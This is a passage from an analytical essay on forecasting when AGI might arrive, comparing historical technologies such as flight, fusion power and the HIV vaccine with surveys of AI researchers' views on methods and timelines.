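Flight in 1901 is the closest match to AI today. Some experiments had partly succeeded, but theory was unreliable, and experts were split into rival schools and disagreed about whether the missing piece was power, control or some unknown force. People who doubt LLMs can compare the companies building them to Langley, who had the most money and the strongest engine but no way to control his machine. LeCun makes a similar criticism when he says LLMs lack a model of how actions change the world. Supporters of LLMs can answer that Langley's big machine never flew,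 while their models keep getting better at more tasks, which makes them more like the Wrights' gliders.

The Wrights could study control separately and cheaply, and they made nearly 1,000 test glides in two months. It is less clear that AI researchers can study a problem such as learning from little experience in small models and trust the results to hold in large ones. This difference makes a quick success less likely for general intelligence.

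How much AI researchers disagree also depends on the level of detail. In 1959 the laser groups agreed about stimulated emission and mirrors but disagreed about potassium and ruby. Similarly, LeCun and the developers of LLMs disagree about what a network should predict, but both train large neural networks on a lot of data. If large neural networks are enough for AGI, this disagreement is like the one about potassium and ruby, and is little evidence of when AGI will arrive. Agreement between the two camps would not bring AGI any closer if every kind of neural network lacks the same essential idea.

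Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that debates about AI's future are mostly disagreements about the history of technology rather than about the technology itself. That is partly true of the choice between these analogies, since people tend to pick the invention that suits their existing forecast. But the choice also involves a technical question that research could answer. If someone found a measurement on small models that reliably predicted which kinds of intellectual work a larger one could do, AGI would look much more like the laser in 1959, and a forecast of a few years or of several decades would have a definite basis.

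## How typical the quick cases are

Flight, fission and the laser are famous partly because someone respected called them distant or unpromising and was soon proved wrong. People collect such remarks because they are funny. Hardly anyone collects the remarks of scientists who correctly said something was decades away, because no single event draws attention to them.

Remembering experts' mistakes more often than their correct forecasts can badly distort the record. Suppose experts call 100 technologies distant, and 10 of them arrive within five years. If we remember half of those 10 but only one in fifty of the other 90, we will remember five quick cases and about two slow ones. We would then conclude that technologies experts call distant usually arrive soon, when only a tenth of them do.

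Histories of invention also leave out whatever people are still trying to invent, which makes the average wait look too short. Looking for slow cases on purpose helps, but it introduces the opposite bias, because examples such as fusion power and an HIV vaccine are well known for how long they have taken. These examples can show that long waits happen and what causes them, but a good estimate of how often they happen requires studies that collect many cases by a set rule.

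### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees, so no solid container can hold it. In the 1950s and 1960s, rival groups tried to hold it with magnetic fields of many shapes. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported heating fuel to about 10 million degrees in a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine in which a current through the fuel supplies part of the magnetic field. Western physicists were sceptical until a British team confirmed the temperature with a laser in Moscow in 1969. Princeton soon converted its largest machine into a tokamak, and much of the field followed.

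By the early 1970s, fusion had something close to an agreed path, the tokamak. Tokamaks then improved a great deal. In 1997 JET, a European machine in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power while its heating systems supplied 24 megawatts. But more than fifty years after researchers converged on the design, no tokamak has supplied any electricity.

Most of the fusion field had not chosen the method that first achieved ignition, a reaction that releases more energy than it took to set off. On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a target containing a capsule of fuel, and the reaction released 3.15 megajoules. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, so a power station would need about a hundred times that output to break even. A tokamak may still be the first to supply electricity.

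There is an old joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. To test it, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, found 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that said how far away fusion was. They separated the first plant to feed the grid from the first commercial plant, and fitted lines and curves to the answers. For the first plant, their curve gives the waits below, to which I have added the dates they imply:

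| Year of forecast | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

Takeda and his co-authors conclude that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating. The first conclusion is fair, since the forecast wait has not stayed at thirty years. But if a forecast is right, the wait should shorten by ten years every decade, and between 1992 and 2002 it grew by nine years. Since 2012 it has shortened at that rate, which shows only that forecasters have stopped moving the date, not that progress is accelerating. We won't know for some time whether 2040 is right.

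The data are also too weak to justify the decimals. Only one of the forecasts for a first plant is from before 2000, so the figure for 1992 is based on very little data. About a dozen of the 45 publications just repeated a version of the joke, in which the wait was usually fifty years between 1996 and 2011, forty in 2014 and 2015, and thirty from 2018. Some of the apparent progress towards commercial fusion therefore comes from the changing number in the joke.

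Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, remembers a different pattern from sixty years in the field. After two decades of research, people promised a reactor in another two decades, and after three decades, in another three, as Lindy's law would suggest. The review's forecasts for commercial fusion fit this pattern at their longest, which was 53 years in 2001, when the programmes were about 50 years old. The shorter forecasts since then don't fit it.

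The review also contains an example of a forgotten sceptical forecast. In 1989 a committee led by John Holdren wrote that large-scale commercial fusion would come in 2015 at the earliest, and probably in 2030 or later. The forecast is still right after 37 years, but it appears in no collection of famous predictions.

Forecasts for fusion still differ widely in 2026. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, is expected to begin running on its full fuel in 2039, and even then it will not generate electricity. According to Takeda and colleagues, three out of four private companies expected to generate fusion power in the 2030s. *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, rejects the publicity that implies commercial fusion within 10 to 20 years. In Gizmodo's *Why is fusion energy always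 10 years away*, Takeda repeats his figure of 17.8 years, though he is also chief strategist of a fusion company.

The newer companies are trying many designs, including tokamaks, lasers and several magnetic shapes that researchers had largely set aside. So researchers agree less about the method than they did in 1980, while the forecast wait has become shorter. *Review of commercial nuclear fusion projects* (2023) attributes part of the revival to high-temperature superconducting tapes, which allow stronger magnets and avoid some old design limits.

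One objection to using fusion as a slow case is that governments never paid for fast progress. In 1976 American planners estimated how soon a reactor would come at various levels of spending, and actual budgets later fell below the level at which they expected never to get one. One expert in the Gizmodo article also says that progress will be proportional to funding. I think the lack of funding explains a good part of the delay. LLMs are not short of money, so fusion is a poor guide to how long an agreed method takes when money is plentiful.

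### The HIV vaccine

Lack of money is a less convincing explanation for the failure to develop an HIV vaccine, since funders were spending around $800 million a year on the research for much of the 2010s. On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, and said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. A small American safety trial began in 1987, though people often quote her as having promised a working vaccine by 1986. Nobody expected so many vaccines to fail after that.

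These are the main trials that tested whether a vaccine prevented infection:

| Trial and year of result | Volunteers | Approach | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004, 2003 | 5,400, mostly gay men in North America | Protein from the virus's surface, to produce antibodies | 6%, indistinguishable from zero |
| VAX003, 2003 | 2,500 people in Bangkok who injected drugs | Much the same | Zero |
| Step, 2007 | 3,000, mostly in the Americas | HIV genes carried by a cold virus, to train immune cells | None, and some vaccinated men had more infections |
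| RV144, 2009 | 16,400 in Thailand | Genes carried by a bird virus, then surface protein | 31% |
| HVTN 505, 2013 | 2,500 in the United States | DNA, then genes carried by a cold virus | None |
| HVTN 702, 2020 | 5,400 in South Africa | RV144 adapted to the local strain | None |
| Imbokodo, 2021 | 2,600 women in southern Africa | Genes pieced together from many strains | 25%, indistinguishable from zero |
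| Mosaico, 2023 | 3,900 gay men and transgender people in the Americas and Europe | Similar to Imbokodo | None |

The one positive result, from Thailand, rests on 51 infections among people who got the vaccine and 74 among those who got the placebo. The true efficacy could have been anywhere from about 1% to 52%. When researchers tried an adapted version in South Africa, they counted 138 infections with the vaccine and 133 without it. Either the vaccine worked only under the conditions in Thailand, or the Thai result was partly luck.

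HIV is a good example of an obstacle shared by different approaches. The virus mutates very fast, covers its surface with sugars that antibodies have trouble getting past, and hides in the DNA of the cells it infects. Almost nobody clears an infection naturally, so researchers have no successful immune response to copy. Vaccines that looked quite different therefore failed for related reasons.

No HIV vaccine is on the market in 2026. Much of the current research tries to use a series of vaccines to get the immune system to make rare antibodies that work against many strains, and early trials have shown that the first steps are possible. Drugs have achieved much of what people wanted from a vaccine. In a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women who received lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, became infected. The United States approved it for prevention in 2025. A forecast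 of "an injection that prevents HIV" would have come true after about forty years, but a forecast of a vaccine would not have come true yet.

### Sudden jumps in technological trends

To get beyond hand-picked stories, we can measure how often technologies leap ahead. If they did so all the time, a field's condition this year would be a poor guide to its condition the next. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for such leaps in 38 historical trends, including building heights, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the energy of explosives. It measures the size of a leap as the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrived at once. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in 5, a leap of 95 years.

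Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a century, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one. The first nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per pound of explosive. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years, and 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps.

Even these low rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The researchers also had to judge by eye whether a trend was regular enough for a departure from it to count, and they expect many minor errors in the data. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* classed 12 of 50 technologies as big discontinuities and supposed that about a third of those, or 8% of the total, would pass the stricter test.

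Some of the jumps resulted from steady progress. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wrights' first aeroplane was about as fast as an ocean liner but could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further every year, and in 1919 one flew far enough to cross the Atlantic non-stop, about four times as fast as the best liner. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped by the equivalent of centuries of progress at the earlier rate, but someone tracking both the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted it.

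Other jumps surprised the experts. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 researchers found a material that superconducts at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero. But a jump in one measurement doesn't always lead to a product soon. Companies took nearly thirty years to build even a small fusion machine with magnets made from the same family of materials.

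A lack of money also caused delays. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic worked for about a month in 1858. There was little doubt about the method by then, but it took until 1866 to lay a lasting cable, and Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support.

AI Impacts also examined trends in AI. It found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that began the deep learning boom, also produced no such jump in the error rate for recognising images when it won a competition in 2012, although there were only two earlier years of results to compare it with. A change of method can transform a field without any single result being far above the trend.

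Most technologies, then, do not arrive suddenly. This gives some reason to expect warning before AGI, but the warning would come from measured progress. AI Impacts did not record whether experts agreed about methods before each jump, so its results don't show how often agreement comes first.

### How long mathematical problems stay open

Mathematical conjectures more closely resemble a field with a missing idea, and there are enough of them to count. A conjecture is a precise statement that somebody believes but nobody has proved, and usually nobody knows which method will settle it.

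A 2010 *New Scientist* article showed how easily the count can go wrong. Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that someone would settle the "P versus NP" problem by 2024. The problem, posed in 1971, is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Readers objected that a sample of solved problems leaves out the ones nobody has been able to solve.

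Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 were solved and 84 were still open. The open ones matter because a conjecture that has been open for 80 years has a total wait of more than 80 years. They simulated conjectures appearing and getting solved, and looked for the pattern that best matched the data. The simplest pattern was a constant hazard rate, with each open conjecture having a 1% chance of being solved each year, which means an average wait of 100 years.

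They put the chance of settling P versus NP by 2024 at 41%, which is the chance of solving a problem within 53 years of 1971 at 1% a year. But the problem was still open when they wrote in 2012, so they should have counted only the remaining 12 years, which give a chance of just 11% at the same rate. Nobody has solved it yet, as a forecaster using the lower figure would have expected.

AI Impacts made its own count of conjectures on Wikipedia. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal used a method that also accounts for open problems and found that half of all conjectures are settled within about 117 years, a rate of 0.6% a year. These two estimates give a conjecture that is open today roughly a 6–10% chance of being settled within ten years.

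A constant rate conflicts with Lindy's law. Under Lindy's law, a problem that has been open for 5 years has a 67% chance of being solved within the next 10, and one open for 100 years has a 9% chance. At a constant 1% a year, both have a 10% chance. We can't tell from the data which is right, because Hisano and Sornette found that several other distributions fitted almost as well. Their main conclusion was that they couldn't be sure of the pattern, because there was too little data and the number of mathematicians had grown too much.

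Wikipedia's list is also a biased sample. A conjecture that someone proves after three years seldom becomes famous, so the list is missing many short waits. For both reasons, 1% a year is probably too low for an ordinary open problem. Stories about inventions have the opposite bias, because people tend to remember the quick cases.

Few conjectures have attracted nearly as many people or as much money as AI does now. Mathematics itself has also changed. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometry conjecture that had been open since 1946. A rate estimated from centuries of human work may therefore be a poor guide to the next ten years, in mathematics or in AI research.

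Still, these rates are much lower than those in the earlier calculations about missing ideas, where each idea took 7 years on average. Someone who thinks AGI needs one idea as hard as a famous conjecture has reason to expect a long wait. But the low rates are not evidence that the missing idea is that hard.

### When industries agree on a design

Economists and management researchers have directly studied one kind of agreement, in which an industry settles on a product layout, called a dominant design, after a period of competing designs. In the best-known study, published in 1990, Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman followed the cement and glass industries from the late nineteenth century to 1980 and the minicomputer industry from 1958 to 1982. They counted a design as dominant once it had more than half of new sales or installations and kept that share for at least four years, according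 to *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006).

In all three industries, companies tried many variations after a technical breakthrough. One standard design generally followed where patents did not interfere. The standard was never the original form of the breakthrough, and it usually performed worse than the best design available at the time.

If this pattern is general, engineers agree on a design only after the first working product exists, often many years after. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in 1886. According to Murmann and Frenken, the petrol engine became the dominant design for cars, over steam and electricity, only in 1902. Someone who expected a working car only after engineers agreed on an engine would have predicted it sixteen years too late.

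However, the definition almost guarantees this result, because a design can't have half of all sales until there are products to sell. Anderson and Tushman measured agreement about what to buy and build, whereas the agreement premise is about what will work at all. Engineers might have agreed for years that some kind of engine could drive a carriage while disagreeing about which kind was best. Still, the study shows that experts can keep arguing about design long after success, so such arguments don't indicate that success is far off.

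The date of agreement also depends on how much detail you consider. Murmann and Frenken point out that the same research on cars found a dominant type of engine in 1902 and a dominant arrangement of cylinders in the 1930s. Agreement can also be temporary. Another study in their review found that aircraft had a dominant design only from 1933 to 1942, after which the variety increased again.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can recognise a dominant design early. Anderson and Tushman thought people could recognise one only in retrospect. Utterback, in *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, cites George White, who disagreed and thought winning designs had recognisable qualities, such as removing a basic technical limit without adding a serious new one. The transformer had that quality in 2017, because it let computers process all the words of a text at once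 during training, but the field was slow to recognise its importance.

Later work has questioned how much the moment of agreement matters to an industry. Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson argue in *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma* that unexpectedly strong sales of one product often lead companies to change course or put them out of business long before a dominant design emerges. ChatGPT may have had a similar effect. The transformer is probably already the dominant design for language models by Anderson and Tushman's definition, yet researchers still disagree about whether it can lead to AGI.

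### How well experts forecast new technology

The famous sceptics could also give the impression that experts are usually too pessimistic. A list of predictions made in advance is a useful check because it includes the forgotten ones. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. It included widespread business use of computers and pocket telephones, but also programmed dreams and artificial moons to light large areas at night.

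Richard Albright evaluated the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), using judgements of which innovations had arrived. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. So outside those two fields, these two forecasters were too optimistic even about developments they thought very likely within a third of a century.

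Albright's explanation was that computing had steady trends to extrapolate. Chips kept getting cheaper and faster, so a forecaster could work out roughly when a known kind of device would become affordable. This is encouraging for forecasts about what more computing power will do for LLMs. It helps less with predicting when someone will find a missing idea, because there is no similar trend to extrapolate.

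One list by two people is a small basis for a general rule. Many of the entries were vague, so judges could reasonably disagree about whether they had come true. A list of likely innovations also can't show how often forecasters wrongly thought something impossible. But Kahn and Wiener's list is a fairer sample than a collection of famous mistakes, because they chose the entries before anyone knew the results.

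### The cases in one table

The table below sorts the main cases by whether most of the field agreed on a method at the date given and whether success came within the next ten years.

| | Success within ten years | No success within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed method** | Nuclear reactor, from 1939; lasting Atlantic telegraph, from 1858 | Fusion power, from 1970; AGI, from 1971, when most researchers favoured hand-written rules; cause of stomach ulcers, from 1954 |
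| **No agreed method** | Flight, from 1901; nuclear reactor, from 1933; bomb material, from 1942; laser, from 1958 | Flight, from 1850; AGI, from 1956; P versus NP, from 1971; HIV vaccine, from 1984 |

Success came within ten years in four of the eight cases without an agreed method, but in only two of the five with one. Treating these counts as frequencies would give a likelihood ratio of about 0.86 for missing agreement, so disagreement would, oddly, be a slight sign that success was near.

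The counts don't show how typical the quick cases are, because the cases aren't a random sample. Most were included because they were surprisingly quick or slow. A case can also move to another cell if the starting date changes, which is why flight, the reactor and AGI each appear twice, or if the agreement required is more or less detailed. The laser would belong in the top row if agreement on mirrors and stimulated emission were enough, and the reactor of 1939 would belong in the bottom row if physicists also had to agree on whether to use graphite or heavy water.

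The top left cell is the most misleading. Engineers often agree on how to build a bridge or the next model of a jet engine and finish it within ten years, but such projects are so common that people rarely write about them. If the table included them all, that cell would hold thousands of cases instead of two.

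## What AI researchers say about methods and dates

Past inventions are an uncertain guide to AI, but we can also ask AI researchers what they expect. If doubts about today's methods were a strong reason to expect a long wait, researchers with those doubts should give much later dates for AGI than those without them. Surveys have covered both methods and dates since 2009, but hardly any let us compare the same person's answers on the two.

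### Surveys from before LLMs

In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at a conference on AGI. *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011) reports that most expected human-level AI within a few decades but disagreed strongly about which milestones would come first, and when. A majority wanted to combine several techniques instead of relying on a single one such as neural networks. They also doubted that massive funding would help much, especially if it went to only a few approaches.

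Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people and got 170 replies. They asked which approaches might contribute most to a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and respondents could tick any number. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures (designs for a whole mind) and algorithms taken from neuroscience, with 42% each. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the three main ingredients of LLMs, ranked fourth, fifth and sixth with 40%, 37% and 36%. A third of respondents ticked methods that were still completely unknown.

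No approach had the support of even half the survey's respondents, so the field was further from an agreed path than it is today. Yet their median date for a 50% chance of a machine with general intelligence was 2040. The most-cited researchers in the sample gave 2050.

### The 76% who doubt that scaling is enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

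Researchers who say that scaling alone is unlikely to produce AGI can still disagree about when it will arrive. One might expect a new idea to produce it by 2030, while another might expect it in 2100. They can also think LLMs will be useful for AGI. A researcher who expects LLMs to supply nine-tenths of the first AGI, and a new kind of memory to supply the rest, should give the same answer about scaling.

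Press reports have often changed AAAI's question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes it as being about scaling up LLMs, but it covered scaling up every current approach. The doubt therefore extends beyond LLMs, though it is only about scaling, which is a narrower claim than "dead end" suggests.

The 76% may represent fewer people than it seems to. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reports it as 76% of 475 people, but AAAI let people choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The percentages in the ethics chapter look like shares of about 160 people. If a similar number answered the AGI questions, the 76% would be about 120 researchers, and they would be the ones most interested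 in the subject.

Two-thirds of the 475 respondents worked mainly at universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, an older approach that uses explicit rules and logic. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* similarly reports that 84% of AI professionals thought neural networks alone would not be enough. "Half symbolic" is hard to define in practice, because LLMs now write and run programs to check their own answers, which one respondent might count as symbolic AI and another might not.

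The report's chapters are less pessimistic than its headline figure. The chapter on AI with a physical body finds no intrinsic obstacle to human-level performance so far, and suggests that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks. Henry Kautz, who wrote the chapter on factual accuracy, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best systems because their impressions are a year or two out of date. If he is right, some of the answers from early 2025 were based on models from 2023.

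### When researchers expect AGI

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys on when advanced AI will arrive. It asks researchers about high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is more demanding than AGI because it includes physical work and sets a limit on cost. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing people invited by mistake.

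The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. It used a definition closer to AGI, but still a demanding one: AI that is better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These are the main results:

| Survey and when people answered | What they were forecasting | Even chance by |
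|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | The same | 2059 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | The same | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | The same | 2098 |
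| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The 2050 date in the last row assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%). The institute also asked superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests), whose median date under the same condition was 2047.

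AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task and when they would be able to do every occupation. The answers to the second question were 56 years later, which is strange because occupations are made of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues note that smaller changes in how people are asked about the same event can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Survey dates are therefore too unstable to show a difference of a few years between people with different views about methods, unless everybody answered the same question.

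When the question was the same, though, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The biggest change, 12 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were taken before and after ChatGPT's success. Researchers saw a method working better than they had expected and moved their dates earlier, but they still didn't agree on a path to AGI or on whether this method would be enough.

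The dates from Müller and Bostrom's survey (2040) and the latest AI Impacts survey (2042) are surprisingly close, given how much the field's views about methods changed in between. This may be a coincidence, since the earlier survey used a definition that was easier to meet and its sample included many people who went to AGI conferences.

### Putting the two answers together

The AAAI and AI Impacts surveys had mostly different respondents, so AAAI's 76% and AI Impacts' 2042 together don't show that most researchers expect scaling to fail and AGI to arrive around 2042 anyway. The AAAI respondents who doubt scaling might expect AGI in 2035 or in 2080.

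Suppose the two groups had the same opinions, so that 76% of each doubted scaling and 50% expected AGI by 2042. At least 26% would then hold both views, because 76 and 50 add up to 26 more than 100. The overlap could be as high as 50%, in which case everyone who expected AGI by 2042 would also doubt scaling. Even under this generous assumption, we couldn't tell from the figures whether doubters expect a longer wait than other researchers.

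Müller and Bostrom asked the same people about methods and dates, but broke down the dates by group of respondents instead of by favoured method. Cybernews, a technology news site, also asked about both in a much newer online survey of 103 researchers, carried out between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. All had published or contributed to papers on AI, some of which had not been peer reviewed. In the survey, AGI meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training.

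About 52% of respondents said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said current methods were enough, and 26% said they might be. On dates, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and 4% thought it was impossible.

These percentages correspond to 54 people who thought a breakthrough was necessary and 68 who thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since there were only 103 people, at least 19 must be in both groups. Assuming nobody who thought AGI already existed also thought it still needed a breakthrough, at least 19 of the 54 people (35%) who thought a breakthrough was necessary expected AGI within five years.

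So the totals imply that at least 35% of these researchers did not think that needing a breakthrough made AGI distant, and the true share could be much higher. The totals are also compatible with a strong link between methods and dates, since all 35 people without an early date could have been among the 54 who thought a breakthrough was needed.

The online survey's sample is small and self-selected. Even if it were random, the 52% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. The median date, three to five years away, is also much earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050. The looser definition probably explains part of the difference, because a system could do a wide range of tasks well and still be worse than most professionals in some occupations.

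### What the doubters would build instead

How long a new method would take to develop depends partly on what it is. World models, which would let a machine test a plan before acting on it, attract the most attention. Transformer describes two ways to build one. Google DeepMind announced in early 2025 that it would make large generative models that simulate the world. Such models predict the actual images. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), leaves out most of the detail. It turns each piece of video into a list of numbers that should capture what matters, and predicts the numbers for a missing piece.

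LeCun's reason is that much of the detail in a video is unpredictable and unimportant, like the exact movement of leaves in the wind. The drawback is that a network can make its predictions perfectly accurate without learning anything, by giving every video the same numbers, so designers have to add something to the training to prevent this. LeCun also wants the machine to plan at several levels, by breaking a large goal into smaller ones and those into single actions.

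Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, wants machines to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. With Andrew Barto he developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s, which improves an estimate by comparing it with a slightly later one:

new *V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the reward that the machine predicts from situation *s* onwards, *r* is any reward it gets on the way to the next situation *s*′, *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards, and *α* sets the size of each correction. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60%, then at 45% after its opponent's reply. With *α* at 0.1 and *γ* at 1, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position to 58.5%. It can learn this way without examples from people. The human brain appears to use much the same rule.

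Chollet, of the ARC Prize, favours program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains a few examples. The difficulty is the number of candidates, since 50 possible instructions allow nearly 100 quadrillion programs of ten steps. If a neural network could narrow the choice to three good instructions at each step, only about 59,000 programs would be left. This is one form of neurosymbolic AI, because it combines a neural network's guesses with an explicit program that can be checked. Marcus also favours neurosymbolic AI, but puts more emphasis on giving the machine explicit facts and rules about the world.

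Other researchers would keep LLMs and fix their flaws. They most often ask for continual learning, which would let a model's parameters or memory improve while people use it. One obstacle is that training a network on new material tends to damage what it learned before. Adding continual learning would be a smaller change than replacing LLMs, but it may still require a new idea.

### Eight researchers and their dates

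The table below compares eight prominent researchers. Sutskever, Sutton and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave their views in long interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in autumn 2025. LeCun's date comes from a talk at an Nvidia conference in March 2025, Chollet's from interviews later that year, and Marcus's from his newsletter in December 2025. Hassabis's views come from his May 2026 speech, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, and Amodei's come from Fortune's account of Davos in January 2026.

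| Researcher | Preferred method | What LLMs lack | Latest dated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | World models that predict abstract summaries | Ability to solve new problems without training for them | Small-scale version of his design in 3–5 years, human level some time later (2025) |
| Sutskever | Mostly undisclosed, but a better way of learning | Ability to generalise as reliably as people | 5–20 years (2025) |
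| Sutton | Reinforcement learning from experience | Goals, and learning from what actually happens | No date in his 2025 interview |
| Chollet | Program synthesis guided by neural networks | Efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks | About 5 years (2025) |
| Marcus | Neurosymbolic AI | Explicit models of the world, reliable reasoning | Not in 2026 or 2027 (2025) |
| Hassabis | LLMs with world models and one or two new ideas | Continual learning, long-term memory, better planning | Possible within 5 years (2026) |
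| Karpathy | LLMs with several improvements | Continual learning, reliable use of computers | About 10 years (2025) |
| Amodei | Scaling LLMs, with reinforcement learning | Little that more training would not supply | Nobel-level research in several fields within 2 years (2026) |

Amodei, the only one of the eight who expects scaling to be more or less enough, gives the earliest date, about the start of 2028. The researchers who doubt today's methods and gave a date for AGI itself all gave later ones, from about 2030 for Chollet to as late as 2045 for Sutskever. But Chollet's and Hassabis's dates are only about two or three years later than Amodei's, while the late end of Sutskever's range is about 15 years later than Chollet's date.

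Researchers who want bigger changes to current methods don't reliably forecast later dates either. Chollet wants a quite different kind of system and expected it in about five years. Karpathy would improve LLMs, which sounds easier, but he expected that to take about ten. He has worked on making neural networks reliable in Tesla's cars, and thinks it takes a long time to turn an impressive demonstration into a dependable product. His forecast is later mainly because he expects slow engineering, rather than because he disagrees about methods.

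Some doubters have also brought their dates forward without changing their minds about LLMs. Chollet used to expect AGI in about ten years. Hassabis was giving five to ten years in early 2025, and has more recently said "possible within five". Amodei appears to have moved slightly the other way. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 (quoted in Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). But "as early as" gives only the near end of a range, so his median may not have changed.

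Eight people are too few to show how researchers in general think. Only one of them, Amodei, believes in scaling, so the comparison depends heavily on his forecast. Adding Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, makes little difference, because he also expects AGI within a couple of years. The forecasts also take different forms. Marcus only ruled out two years, and a date that Hassabis calls possible may not be the one he thinks most likely.

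### Who answers, and what they have to gain

People who lead AI companies have a financial reason to say that AGI is near. Kristian Kersting, a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that the companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". Amodei and Brockman, for example, need investors to keep paying for larger models.

The doubters also have something to gain. LeCun, Sutskever and Chollet have each started an organisation to pursue something other than ordinary scaling, so they need backers to believe both that LLMs will fall short and that the alternative will work fairly soon. A founder who thought a new method would take until 2070 would find it hard to raise money, which may explain why the doubters in the table give such early dates. Professors without a company to finance can say 2070 without that risk, and they make up most of AAAI's sample.

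Hassabis's view that LLMs aren't enough is harder to explain by self-interest, because he runs one of the leading LLM developers and could benefit from saying that they are. His view therefore deserves somewhat more weight than the same opinion from someone selling an alternative. His early date doesn't deserve extra weight, since it suits his company.

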